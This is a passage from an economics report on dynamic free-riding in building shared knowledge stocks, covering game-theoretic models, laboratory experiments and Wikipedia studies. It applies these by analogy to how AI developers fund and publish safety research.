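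Greater patience also doesn't bring the bad equilibria closer to the efficient stock when knowledge depreciates at 10% a year. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 leaves the lowest reversible steady state at about 2, while the efficient stock grows from 428 to 758. The constructed irreversible equilibrium falls from 4% to 3.5% of the efficient stock.

The formula implies that developers have little room to beat the static outcome when safety research produces knowledge that needs no upkeep, such as a theorem. They have much more room with test suites and trained staff, which need constant upkeep, provided that they expect one another to maintain whatever exists.

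### Can self-interested actors reach the efficient stock?

Dockner and Nishimura describe an equilibrium that seems to be better than the static outcome. In their model, no agent would contribute on its own, although the group would gain from a positive stock. Nobody contributes in the static version of the game, or in the dynamic one when agents commit to their plans in advance. But when agents can adjust their contributions to the current stock, there is an equilibrium in which everyone contributes. Each agent's rule keeps the others indifferent at every stock, much as in the model of Battaglini and colleagues, and a constant in the rule can be chosen so that the steady state is the efficient stock.

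This requires the agents to be patient. If the group's total benefit is the square root of the stock, the condition is n < 2 + d/r, where n is the number of agents, d is the depreciation rate and r is the discount rate. With 10% depreciation, the condition holds for at most three agents at a 5% discount rate and at most eleven at 1%.

However, the efficient steady state is unstable. At that level, the slope of the paper's formula for next year's stock is 1 + r, so a deviation of one unit grows to 1 + r units a year later. A group that starts exactly at the efficient stock can stay there, but one that starts slightly below it drifts to a lower steady state. If the group starts slightly above it, the rule makes contributions grow without limit, faster than the discount rate, and any agent would do better to stop paying. The result shows that efficiency is consistent with equilibrium behaviour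 at one particular stock, but it doesn't show how a group could reach that stock from a smaller one.

The same number appears in the table of the three developers. For them to be indifferent at the efficient stock of 428, the slope m would have to be 1/δ = 1 + r = 1.05. A slope above 1 makes that steady state unstable, so Battaglini and colleagues, who count only stable steady states, find that even the best equilibrium falls short of the efficient stock. The mathematics is the same in both papers, but they differ on whether an unstable steady state counts. As r approaches zero, the slope approaches 1 and this disagreement disappears.

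*Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* finds that actors who harvest a shared renewable resource eventually overexploit it. In some equilibria, however, the stock first stays arbitrarily close to the efficient level for an arbitrarily long time.

### Which equilibrium would actors end up in?

If the game has both good and bad equilibria, the outcome depends on which one the actors expect. Most authors assume that the actors talk beforehand and agree on the best one. Jaakkola and Wagener therefore describe climate negotiations as a way to choose an equilibrium, which may matter more than bargaining over how to divide a small gain. No court needs to enforce such an agreement, because nobody gains by deviating alone if they expect the others to comply.

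De Frutos and Martín-Herrán (2017), in *Selection of a Markov perfect Nash equilibrium in a class of differential games*, study a pollution game without such talks, in which two countries independently pick their initial rates of emissions. Every pair of rates within a certain range belongs to exactly one equilibrium, possibly an asymmetric one, and the countries then play that equilibrium. When pollution starts low and is set to rise, each country does better by picking a higher rate, whatever the other picks. Both therefore pick the highest rate in the range, which belongs to the piecewise-linear equilibrium, the worst of the symmetric ones. Even a prior agreement on the best equilibrium would not help, because each country would gain by breaking it when it picked its rate. When pollution starts high and is set to fall, the incentives reverse and the countries' choices lead to the best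 equilibrium.

Their argument carries over to Fershtman and Nitzan's public good, with an encouraging result that they do not discuss. From the equation for V, an actor's payoff in the chosen equilibrium is

(1/r) × [aS − bS²/2 − uᵢ²/2 + uᵢ × (rate of change of S)].

Raising uᵢ while the other actors' initial rates stay fixed changes the bracket by exactly the rate of change of S. If the stock is growing, each actor prefers an equilibrium in which it starts with a higher contribution. So developers building up safety knowledge from almost nothing would lean towards the good equilibria, while a group whose inherited stock is shrinking would lean towards the bad ones.

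It would be unwise to rely on this argument because it assumes a lot of coordination. Two actors who cannot talk must both know which complete pair of strategies goes with each pair of opening moves.

Other ways of choosing among equilibria favour the linear one. De Frutos and Martín-Herrán review work by Driskill and by Cartigny and Michel on games that end at a fixed date. These games have a single equilibrium, which approaches the linear one as the end date moves further away. Actors who expect the game to end at a known time, however distant, would then have no good equilibrium to coordinate on. Başar's criterion also leaves just one equilibrium, the one that is robust to random disturbances of the stock. Jaakkola and Wagener disagree about the effect of noise and conjecture, but have not proved, that all their equilibria survive as limits of games with less and less of it.

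Even if they are right, noise would be a practical problem for the threshold equilibria, because the good steady state is stable on one side only. A surplus of safety knowledge disappears quickly, but a small loss, such as a test suite that suddenly stops working, starts a slow decline that everyone's strategy then reinforces. All the actors would then be better off if they agreed to forget the loss and start again. Jaakkola and Wagener acknowledge that each of their equilibria has some starting stocks from which the actors would want to renegotiate in this way. If the actors expect to do so, the threat that sustained the good steady state no longer deters them. Punishments for past behaviour, which the Markov restriction excludes, often have the same problem.

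Of the considerations here, only irreversibility narrows the range of possible steady states without relying on talks or shared expectations, and it leaves a single one only when knowledge hardly depreciates. For knowledge that needs upkeep, theory does not determine which steady state will result. *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016) reports that groups in the laboratory accumulated more when contributions were irreversible, but too slowly.

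## What changes when knowledge pays off only past a threshold, or when success is uncertain?

In the games so far, every extra unit of knowledge brought some benefit right away. Some safety research may instead be like a bridge, which is useless until it is finished. For example, a method for proving that a model will never act against its instructions could be worth very little until it works on a full-sized model. Economists call a good like this a discrete public good.

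### Projects that pay only on completion

Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, study partners who take turns paying for a joint project and cannot get their money back. On the game's only equilibrium path, the partners may abandon a project that is worth more to them than it costs.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Two partners each gain 10 from completion, each unit of the project costs 1, and a benefit loses 10% of its value if it comes one turn later. Working backward from the end, suppose R units are missing. The partner whose turn it is can finish the project and get 10 − R, or get 9 by passing and letting the other finish next turn. It therefore finishes only if at most one unit is missing.

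If a little more than the last unit is missing, a partner can pay for everything except that unit and leave it to the other, which is worth 9 to the partner who pays first. If that partner passes instead, the other does the same, and the first pays for the last unit two turns from now, which is worth 0.81 × (10 − 1) = 7.29. It will therefore pay at most the difference, 1.71. The most a partner will pay is 1.39 one turn earlier, 1.12 the turn before that, and so on. Together with the last unit, these amounts add up to 10. The pair therefore never starts a project that costs more than 10, although together they would gain from any project that costs less than 20. In this example, having a partner doesn't make any larger project possible.

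Admati and Perry also show that the outcome is efficient in what they call a subscription game, where partners make pledges and pay only if the pledges cover the whole cost.

*Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (Marx and Matthews, 2000) models players who can contribute in every round and see only the total contributed. Small contributions over many rounds can then finish a project that a single round could not, if completion brings an extra benefit. Suppose that three developers face a 30-unit project. Each unit costs its contributor 1 and is worth 0.5 to each of the three, and completion brings each of them a bonus of 1. If there is only one round, a developer that skips a share of x saves x but loses 0.5x plus the bonus, so it will contribute at most 2. Together the three would contribute at most 6, which is too little to finish the project, so they contribute nothing.

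With three rounds, each developer can contribute 4 units, then 4, then 2. They are willing to contribute in the last round because only 6 units are missing by then. A developer that skips its 4 units in the second round saves a net 2, but leaves 10 units for the last round. That is more than the group will contribute, so everyone stops, and the developer loses the gain of 2 that the last round would have brought it. That loss is just enough to keep it contributing. In the first round it has even more to lose. Each developer ends up with a gain of 6, but this depends on a bonus of 1, without which nobody would contribute in the last round and so nobody would have a reason to contribute earlier.

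Unlike in the example with two partners, unfinished work here already has some value and the number of rounds is fixed, so a developer cannot leave its share for the others to do later. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) tested the idea in the laboratory and found that people gave more over several rounds, but the completion bonus was not the reason.

### When one contribution encourages the next

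Kessing (2007), in *Strategic Complementarity in the Dynamic Private Provision of a Discrete Public Good*, studies a continuous-time game like Fershtman and Nitzan's, except that the benefits start only once the good is complete. This change makes contributions strategic complements, meaning that an actor gives more if others have given more, whereas in Fershtman and Nitzan's game they are strategic substitutes and an actor gives less.

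Impatient actors work harder as a project nears completion, because they exert effort immediately but receive the reward only at the end. Each contribution brings the end nearer for everyone, so it raises how much the others are willing to do next. Georgiadis (2014) proves in *Projects and Team Dynamics* that effort rises with progress in this way even when progress is partly random.

Georgiadis and Powell (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Dynamic Provision of Public Goods*, set out a version without randomness that is easy to solve from the last unit backwards. Each actor's cost is again u²/2 per year. Without yearly benefits and depreciation, the earlier equation for the value V of the game to one actor shrinks to

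rV = (n − ½)u².

Take five developers with a discount rate of 10%, and let completion be worth 5 to each of them (invented values again, chosen to give round results). At the moment of completion V is 5, so 0.5 = 4.5u² and each developer contributes at a rate of 1/3. Differentiating the equation, with u = V′ as before, shows that u rises by r/(2n − 1) for each unit of progress, which here is 1/90. With 15 units to go, each developer therefore contributes at a rate of 1/3 − 15/90 = 1/6. With 30 units to go the rate is zero, so the group never starts a project longer than that. (One formula in the notes has an extra factor of 1/n. The numbers here follow from the notes' own condition that each agent receives its full reward on completion.)

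The five developers take 12.5 years to finish a 15-unit project. If they had committed to their plans in advance, each would have ignored the effect of its work on the others. The final rate would still be 1/3, but contributions would be much lower early on, and the project would take 23 years. They would also refuse any project larger than 16.7 units. So developers who react to the stock do better than those who don't, which reverses the ranking in Fershtman and Nitzan's game.

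Free-riding still occurs. Georgiadis proves that at every stage of the project, each team member works less than would be best for the team. The table shows the same example for different group sizes.

| Developers | Longest project they finish | Longest project worth finishing | Years for 15 units | Efficient number of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | never | never |
| 3 | 22.4 | 30 | 18.5 | 6.9 |
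| 5 | 30 | 50 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 43.6 | 100 | 8.0 | 1.6 |

*Noncooperative Dynamic Contribution to a Public Project* also finds that, in a game of this kind, groups that don't cooperate give up large projects worth completing and take too long to complete the rest.

Adding developers helps a lot here, whereas in Fershtman and Nitzan's game it could even lower the stock. Georgiadis separates two effects of team size. A larger team gives each member more reason to leave the work to others, but it also finishes sooner, which makes the reward worth more today. The gain in speed matters more when the project is far from completion, but free-riding outweighs it near the end. In the example, each of the five developers works harder than a lone developer would while more than 7.5 units remain, and less hard after that. If everyone gets the full reward regardless of team size, as with a public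 good, Georgiadis finds that members are always better off in a larger team.

When no developer would finish a project alone, as with 15 units to go, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to work, because a developer that expects no help won't start. In Georgiadis's main model, where progress is random, this no-effort equilibrium disappears, but only because luck can complete the project even if nobody works. When Georgiadis makes the randomness depend on effort, so that an idle project stays where it is, the no-effort equilibrium returns.

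Patience also has a different effect here than it did for durable stocks with good equilibria. At a discount rate of 1% instead of 10%, the five developers would take 31 years to accumulate the 15 units, because none of them is in a hurry. The delay hurts them less, and each is better off than at 10%.

The encouragement depends on actors being fairly similar. *Heterogeneity, impatience, and dynamic private provision of a discrete public good* finds that when groups discount the future at different rates, the result for identical actors can be relied on only when the difference is small. Actors may also disagree about when the project is complete. In *Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision*, Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert (2016) model two partners of unequal efficiency who choose the size of their project. The more efficient partner wants a smaller project, and as they work, that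 partner's preferred size shrinks while the other's grows.

### Research that may not succeed

Researchers often don't know whether their approach can work at all, unlike bridge-builders, who know the bridge will stand once it is finished. Researchers learn more about whether it can work from each attempt, and if they share their results, that information is itself a public good.

Economists model uncertain success with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. One lever pays a known amount. The other is either better or worse, and players can find out which only if someone pulls it. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) give several players the same machine and let them watch one another. Each player pulls the risky lever too rarely because they can learn from the others' pulls instead.

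*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) shows the size of this effect most clearly. In its game, the risky lever pays out at random moments if it is good and never if it is bad. A single payout therefore proves to everyone that the lever is good. Until then, each year without a payout makes everyone more pessimistic.

Suppose three developers each have one research team. A team working on an established approach produces a payoff of 1 a year. A team working on a new approach makes a breakthrough roughly every ten years if the approach is sound, for an average payoff of 2 a year, and produces nothing if it isn't. The discount rate is 5%, and everyone initially gives the new approach a 50% chance of being sound. Each developer keeps the payoff from its own breakthroughs, so the developers share only information.

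Keller and colleagues derive the belief at which N players acting together should give up:

μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs],

where s is the yearly value of the established work, g is the yearly value of a sound new approach, and μ is the discount rate divided by the breakthrough rate. Here μ is 0.5. A developer on its own should give up when its belief falls to 25%. Three developers acting together should go on until 12.5%, because a breakthrough would help all of them. If no breakthrough comes, that means 19.5 team-years of work instead of 11, and the chance of discovering a sound approach is 86% instead of 67%.

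When the three act separately and use the same strategy, they stop when their belief falls to 25%, as a single developer would. This stopping point is the same for any number of developers. But they slow down long before they reach it. At a belief of 40%, each puts only 23% of its team on the new approach, so together they do less than a single developer, who would still use a full team. At 35%, each puts in 7%. Without a breakthrough, a single developer's belief would fall to 30% after eight and a half years, while three developers would take more than thirty years to reach the same belief.

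Each of the three developers is only slightly better off than a developer alone, because each saves on research that the others may do. At a belief of 40%, the chance to try the new approach raises a lone developer's payoff by about 8% over the established work. It raises the payoff of each of the three by about 9%, but would raise it by about 20% if they worked together, so free-riding removes nearly all the value of sharing results.

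Players can do better by taking turns. Keller and colleagues construct equilibria in which one player experiments while the others wait, and then they swap. If they swap a limited number of times, the last player to experiment stops at 25%, as a lone player would. If they swap infinitely often, with shorter and shorter turns, there is no last player, and the total amount of research can come close to the efficient amount, although it still takes too long.

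Bolton and Harris found an opposing effect that is missing from this example. In their model, news arrives in small pieces, some good and some bad. A player that keeps trying when everyone is pessimistic may find a result that is inconclusive but promising enough to bring the others back. Their further research then benefits the first player. This encouragement effect can keep a player going past the point where it would have given up alone.

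Keller and colleagues explain why the prospect of encouraging others' research gives a pioneer no extra incentive in their game. For that incentive to exist, an early result must lead others to do more research, and that research must still be useful to the pioneer. A breakthrough in their game meets only the first condition, because it settles everything and leaves the pioneer nothing to learn. An interpretability method that works on small models might meet both, if other developers then test it on larger models and their results help its inventor. This example is an analogy, as neither paper deals with AI.

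Publishing every result immediately may not maximize the total amount of research. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* finds that when results are public, players stop experimenting at the same point as a player working alone, even if a mediator helps them coordinate. When results are private, players can reach the socially best pattern of experimentation by exchanging unverifiable yes-or-no messages, provided they start out optimistic enough and success is not too likely in any one attempt. A player that sees others still experimenting can take this as a hint that they have succeeded, which gives it a reason to continue.

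### Delay and deadlines

Members of a research team often can't see how hard the others are working. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies such a team when nobody knows whether the project can succeed. Members work less than they should and put work off. As time passes without success, their effort dwindles but never quite stops. A larger team takes longer to succeed, if it ever does.

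This is almost the opposite of what happens in Georgiadis's projects, where effort rises over time and larger teams do better. Georgiadis attributes the difference to how the project advances. If it can succeed at any moment, a member's work today may make the others' work tomorrow unnecessary, so contributions are substitutes. Repeated failure also gives the team a reason to slow down. If the project advances step by step, today's work leaves the others with less to do before the reward, and seeing that progress gives them a reason to speed up.

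Bonatti and Hörner find that deadlines help, because partners can no longer count on the others to do the work later. Better monitoring doesn't necessarily help. An earlier version, Hörner and Bonatti's *Collaborating* (2009), adds that dividing the work into stages helps, and that differences between the partners lengthen the project.

Deadlines can also work well for projects that advance step by step, a case that Georgiadis and Powell solve. By their formulas, each of the five developers with 15 units to go has a payoff of 1.25 without a deadline, compared with 2.45 under the efficient plan. If the reward disappears after five years, they finish in five years and each gets 2.34. With a deadline at the efficient date, 3.6 years, the payoff is within 0.1% of the efficient one. But a group that had missed the deadline would much rather extend it than throw the work away, and if everyone expects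 an extension, the deadline has no effect.

*Delay and deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) describes another problem. In its model, each partner privately knows whether their own part has succeeded. Partners who have not succeeded free-ride on the others when the deadline is far off, and those who have succeeded keep quiet about it when the deadline is close so that the others don't relax. A deadline that makes a group of developers work harder could therefore also make them slower to share what they have found.

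### Random shocks to the stock

Knowledge can also lose value suddenly, as when a new type of model makes an old test useless. In Fershtman and Nitzan's game, such shocks matter little. If they are equally large at every level of the stock, the linear strategies don't change, since the shocks only subtract a constant from everyone's payoff. If they are proportional to the stock, with typical yearly swings of 20%, the three developers of the earlier example react a little more strongly and their average stock falls from 12.8 to 12.3. The efficient stock also falls, from 15.8 to 15.2, so the shortfall stays at about 19%.

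The results differ if a unit costs the same however fast an actor contributes. Kwon (2019), in *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty*, studies two players whose shared stock tends to decline and also moves at random. A single player would set a minimum level and top up the stock at once whenever it fell below. With two players, each would prefer the other to top it up. In one equilibrium, both wait and contribute only gradually, so the stock stays below the minimum for a while after a bad shock.

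Kwon notes that without shocks, an outsider might not be able to tell the two cases apart, because both settle at a steady level. So a well-maintained set of safety tests in calm times would be weak evidence that developers would repair it quickly after a setback. Kwon also finds that the gradual equilibrium breaks down if the players differ, because at least one of them then tops up the stock promptly. Such differences reduce the inefficiency in Kwon's model, whereas they made the delay worse in Hörner and Bonatti's teams.

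Georgiadis shows that randomness makes actors work harder on a project when it is far from completion, because they have little to lose and might get lucky, and less hard when it is close to completion.

### Gradual risk reduction or a single solution

None of these papers studies AI alignment, so applying their results to it is an inference. If each finding reduces risk a little, but by less than the one before, contributions are substitutes over time. If safety depends on a single solution that is useless until complete, contributions can be complements, where early spending can encourage more spending later and the main danger is that nobody starts.

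Most safety research probably yields some benefit along the way and more on completion. Georgiadis examines projects of this kind. His calculations suggest that when the benefits along the way are large compared with the final reward, effort can rise at first and fall later, because actors who already enjoy most of the benefit gain less from finishing. Developers might therefore encourage one another while a method is still far from usable, then start to free-ride once a partial version is good enough for their own products.

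The models with a completion threshold also assume that everyone knows where it is, which is hardly true of alignment. Suppose the solution needs some unknown number of units between 0 and 100, all equally likely. After 50 units without success, the chance that the next one completes the solution has risen from 1% to 2%, so past work makes further work more attractive. But researchers who don't even know the order of magnitude might spread their beliefs evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000,000. The chance that the next unit succeeds is then about 0.9% after 10 units and only 0.1% after 100. Unsuccessful work makes everyone more pessimistic, as in the bandit games, and contributions can be substitutes again even though only a complete solution is worth anything.

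## How do people behave when they build a lasting public good together?

Theory does not determine which of many possible stocks a group will end up with, so economists have had people play these games for money. In the most detailed experiment, Battaglini and colleagues ran ten sessions with 129 students at Caltech and Columbia University.

### The laboratory game

The students played in groups of three or five. Each round, every player received 20 tokens in a three-person group or 16 in a five-person group. Players earned 1 for each token they kept and put the rest into a common stock S, which paid every member 4√S in that round and kept paying in later rounds. The stock did not depreciate.

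After each round someone rolled an eight-sided die, and the game ended on a one or a two. The 0.75 probability of continuing gives players the same reason to care about later rounds as a discount factor of 0.75. Games lasted a little under five rounds on average. After each game the students formed new groups and started again from zero, ten times per session. They could not talk, but after each round they saw how much every group member had contributed. Most earned between $20 and $50.

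In half of the sessions, contributions were irreversible. In the other half, a player could also withdraw tokens, up to an equal share of the stock.

With these payoffs, the stand-alone level is 64, and the efficient level is 576 for three players and 1,600 for five. When contributions are irreversible, theory predicts 64 for both group sizes. When they are reversible, it allows any steady state from about 7 to 64 for three players, and from about 5.5 to 64 for five. Battaglini and colleagues predicted the lowest value in each range, because it belongs to the only equilibrium in which players are never indifferent between contributing a little more and a little less.

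| Group and rule | Predicted steady state | Predicted after ten rounds | Efficient after ten rounds | Observed median, rounds 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, reversible | 7.1 | 7.1 | 576 | 16 |
| Five players, reversible | 5.5 | 5.5 | 800 | 26 |
| Three players, irreversible | 64 | 43.6 | 576 | 306 |
| Five players, irreversible | 64 | 42.2 | 800 | 350 |

(Five players cannot reach 1,600 in ten rounds, even if they contribute everything they have.)

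All four stocks fell well short of the efficient one. Groups that could withdraw ended up far below the stand-alone level of 64, while groups that could not ended up at about five times that level. Because benefits grow with the square root of the stock, a stock of 306 gave three players 73% of the income per round that the efficient stock would have given them, and a stock of 16 gave them 17%.

Few games lasted long enough to show where the stock would settle. The table's median of 16 comes from just 17 observations. Four three-person groups with irreversible contributions played for seventeen rounds, and their median stock was 496 and still growing.

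### Early generosity and what became of it

In theory, three players with reversible contributions should together have put in about 7 tokens in the first round and nothing afterwards. The median group put in 29 in the first round and had a stock of 39.5 after the second. Members then began withdrawing tokens, and the median stock fell to 20 after the third round and 11 after the fifth. Withdrawals made up 28% of decisions in these three-person groups and 36% in the five-person groups.

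Contributions also fell over time under irreversibility. Members of three-person groups contributed an average of 65% of their tokens in the first round and 29% in the tenth. Battaglini and colleagues report a similar decline in ordinary static experiments, where contributions typically start at 40% to 60% of the optimal level and drop to between 10% and 20% after ten rounds. Under irreversibility, however, early contributions stayed in the stock instead of disappearing as they do in a static experiment. Part of the advantage of irreversibility therefore comes from this accumulation, and a stock at half of its efficient level doesn't mean that people were still contributing half of what they should.

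The rest of the advantage seems to come from expectations. In the first round there was nothing to withdraw, so players had the same choices under both rules. The median player in a three-person group still contributed 15 tokens when contributions were irreversible and 10 when they were reversible. In five-person groups the medians were 14 and 11. People apparently held back under the reversible rule because they expected others to withdraw tokens later, which is a form of dynamic free-riding.

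Players did not contribute less as they gained experience. Stocks were about the same in the last five games of a session as in the first five when contributions were reversible, and higher in the last five when contributions were irreversible. Five-person groups also built somewhat larger stocks than three-person groups, although theory predicts slightly smaller ones. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of group size, because it was statistically significant in only about half of the rounds and the larger groups had 80 tokens a round to spend instead of 60.

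### Did players respond only to the stock?

The predictions in the table assume stock-dependent strategies. If players also reward and punish one another for past behaviour, three players with reversible contributions could in theory sustain a stock of 520, because the others would drain it if anyone shirked. With irreversible contributions, they could punish shirking only by no longer contributing, so the best possible outcome is no better than with reversible ones. The groups actually did better with irreversible contributions, which favours the stock-dependent prediction.

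Battaglini and colleagues also tested the assumption more directly, with 54 students who played one-round games. The experimenters set the starting stock at one of eight values from 0 to 35. They paid players for the final stock as before, plus what it would in theory have been worth to them in later rounds of the reversible game. A player who looks ahead and responds only to the stock should contribute the same amount in the one-round game as in the reversible game. Nobody in the one-round game can reward or punish anyone later, so higher contributions in the reversible game would suggest that players were doing so there.

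For starting stocks from 5 to 20, contributions in the long and short games did not differ significantly. Three-person groups contributed significantly more in the long game when the stock was 0, 25, 30 or 35. The gap was widest at 35, where the average player added 4.2 tokens in the long game and withdrew 7.5 in the short one. In five-person groups, the difference was significant at the 5% level only at a stock of 30.

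The large gap at a stock of 35 may partly reflect selection, because only unusually cooperative groups reached that stock in the long game, whereas the experimenters assigned it to everyone in the short game.

Players also contributed more after a round in which their group had contributed more, and less after one in which contributions had been very unequal. Battaglini and colleagues classify 79% of players as conditional cooperators (people who give more when others have given more) when contributions were irreversible, but only 27% when they were reversible. They have no good explanation for the difference. In the irreversible games, players contributed about one token less for every 100 extra tokens in the stock, and about 1.3 tokens more for every extra token in the group's average contribution in the previous round. These are correlations, but they suggest that when contributions couldn't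 be withdrawn, players paid more attention to one another than to the stock.

Vespa (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, studied the use of a shared resource and found that people had trouble cooperating even when they stood to gain a lot by doing so. The most common behaviour fitted strategies that respond only to the size of the stock, although these became less common as the gains from cooperation grew. According to Battaglini and colleagues, Vespa's results suggest that cooperation may be possible when players have two actions, but not when they have three.

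People cooperate more readily in simpler games. In *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, Vespa and Wilson (2017) extended the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, by letting the situation change over time. Their subjects tended towards conditional cooperation. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that behaviour moved closer to the stock-only prediction when the game had more possible states, but not when they added a little random noise. So people may rely on the stock alone when the history gets too complicated to follow.

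### Is cooperation harder when effects last?

None of these experiments compares a lasting good with an otherwise identical one that disappears after each round. *Carbon is forever* (Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni, 2018) makes that comparison for pollution, with 180 participants in groups of four. Each participant chose a level of emissions from 1 to 18. Higher emissions brought the participant private income but harmed the whole group. In one version, all the harm came immediately. In another, half of the accumulated pollution disappeared each round, and in a third it never disappeared. A unit of emissions caused the same expected total harm in every version, so the efficient level was always 3 and the self-interested level always 12.

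Average emissions were 9.4 when the harm was immediate, 8.8 when pollution halved and 8.5 when it was permanent. If 12 counts as no cooperation and 3 as full cooperation, participants achieved 29%, 35% and 33% of full cooperation, and the differences are not statistically significant. Participants did start more cautiously when pollution was permanent, with average first-round emissions of 6.4 instead of 8.3, but their emissions then rose faster. About a third of the groups with permanent pollution ended with average emissions above 15, which is worse than the self-interested level.

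Participants also emitted more as the stock of pollution grew, so they made less effort as the situation got worse. In the linear equilibrium of Fershtman and Nitzan's game, people contribute more when the situation is worse. In this experiment, each unit of pollution did the same harm at any stock, so in the simplest equilibrium emissions do not depend on the stock. The participants' behavior looks more like the threshold equilibria, in which everyone gives up once the stock passes a certain level. Participants may also have been reacting to each other, because a high stock means that group members have emitted a lot. Calzolari and colleagues estimate that between 21% and 36% of participants, depending on the version of the experiment, raised their emissions sharply after others had done so.

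Agranov, Fréchette and colleagues (2016) used a two-period game to separate the two kinds of shortfall and found evidence of both. But their subjects bargained over a durable public good as a legislature would, so the result does not carry over directly to voluntary contributions.

Irreversibility was less helpful in a later experiment by Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023), *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games*. It lowered contributions in the early periods of a repeated two-player game, and a gap between the players' first contributions then lasted a long time. The results may differ because irreversibility has two effects. It stops others from taking out a player's contribution, but it also stops a player who has given too much from correcting the mistake. The first effect matters most when others could otherwise take from the stock, as in the game of Battaglini and colleagues.

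*An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game* had pairs of people harvest a resource in continuous time. The pairs settled at several different steady states, as theory allows, and simple rules of thumb led to resource levels close to those of the best equilibrium. How aggressively people harvested depended on the initial stock, which suggests that starting with a healthy stock can improve the outcome.

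### Shared knowledge outside the laboratory

Wikipedia is a lasting stock of knowledge that volunteers build and anyone can use. *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) examines a natural experiment at its Chinese edition, when a block cut off users in mainland China but contributors elsewhere could still edit. Those who could still edit cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. If contributions were simple substitutes, they would have contributed more, to make up for some or all of what the blocked users no longer wrote.

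Zhang and Zhu attribute the drop to social effects: contributors enjoy writing for and with other people, and they enjoy it more when the group is larger. A contributor who cared only about having a good encyclopedia to read would not have minded losing the other people. But the block removed both readers and fellow editors, so it does not show how people respond to a larger or smaller stock when their audience stays the same.

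In a cleaner test, Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues (2021, *Externalities in Knowledge Production*) added content to randomly chosen Wikipedia pages, left similar pages alone and followed both for four years. If a larger stock discourages contributions, the pages with added content should have grown more slowly afterwards. The estimates rule out an effect of more than 12% on the growth in length. A 2020 version of the paper also reports more editing of the expanded pages in the first two years, which suggests that, if anything, the added content encouraged contributions.

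The 12% refers to a page's later growth, but the theory is about how much of the added text others offset. If the added text were a tenth of what a page would have gained anyway, others could have offset all of it and the effect would still have been below 12%. The experiment therefore makes strong crowding out of later growth unlikely but is less informative about a small offset.

### From students and volunteers to firms and states

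No experiment of this kind has used AI developers or governments, so any application to them is an inference. Their number may be close to that in the laboratory groups, but a company's managers have to justify a safety budget to investors, and a minister has to justify one to voters. A student in an experiment can contribute 15 of 20 tokens out of decency or to set an example. The early generosity is therefore the result least likely to carry over. Without it, groups with irreversible contributions might have ended up much closer to the predicted 64 than to 306.

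The first-round difference between reversible and irreversible contributions is probably a better guide, because it comes from a concern firms and states share, that others will undo what they pay for. But the experiment combined irreversibility with a stock that never depreciated, so it has no bearing on safety infrastructure, where others can undo a contribution by neglecting upkeep.

Students in the main experiment also knew exactly what everyone had contributed. Developers can read one another's published research but usually can't see how much effort went into it or what remains unpublished. Lee and colleagues found that imperfect monitoring made conditional cooperation harder and persistently reduced contributions, so the laboratory results may be too optimistic on this point.

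The experimental results may be too pessimistic in another respect, because the students could not communicate. Firms and states can negotiate, hire people to monitor others, and agree on which equilibrium to aim for. The results on complicated games may also apply less to organisations that can afford to analyse them than to students with a few minutes per decision.

The Wikipedia evidence probably applies more to individual researchers than to the organisations that employ them. A safety researcher may well work harder when many colleagues elsewhere will read and build on the results. If a large developer closed its safety team, researchers at other companies could lose some motivation, even as their managers saw more reason to hire additional safety researchers.

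## How well does AI safety knowledge fit the assumptions of these models?

In the theoretical and laboratory versions of these games, everyone can use the stock and see how large it is, and players add to it only for the benefit they share. Some AI safety work comes close to this, but much of it differs in ways that can weaken or strengthen free-riding. The evidence below concerns the assumptions one at a time, and its implications for free-riding are inferences.

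### Can others use it?

Anyone can use a published method, and there is a good case that the benefits to others are large. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reports that economists consistently find more spillovers (benefits to those who did not pay) from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other assets. Safety research is mostly intangible. Spillovers also tend to be large for exploratory research, where a firm pays a fixed cost up front. Trout concedes that much safety research only refines established techniques, but notes that several branches, such as the control of untrustworthy models, are just a few years old. Trout strongly suspects that firms undersupply exploratory work but does not estimate by how much. Trout works at a company that underwrites AI risks, and the article recommends mandatory insurance.

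Citations suggest that AI safety knowledge spreads beyond the organization that produces it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares generative AI papers from large AI companies and leading American universities. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than the universities. However, a citation shows only that someone read the paper, not that a rival used the method.

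Developers may be growing more secretive. DeepMind has placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and now requires several approvals before publication, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of a Financial Times report. The embargoed papers need not be about safety, but former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had become wary of papers that might make its Gemini models look less safe than their rivals.

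Counts of safety papers do not show a retreat. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists research relevant to extreme risks from nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind together published 22 such papers in 2023, 34 in 2024, 38 in 2025 and 20 in the first five months of 2026. All of the growth between 2024 and 2025 came from Anthropic, whose count rose from 11 to 20 while OpenAI's fell from 12 to 9 and DeepMind's from 11 to 9. In early 2026 OpenAI and DeepMind were publishing faster again. The other six companies published 13 papers over the whole period, and four of them published none.

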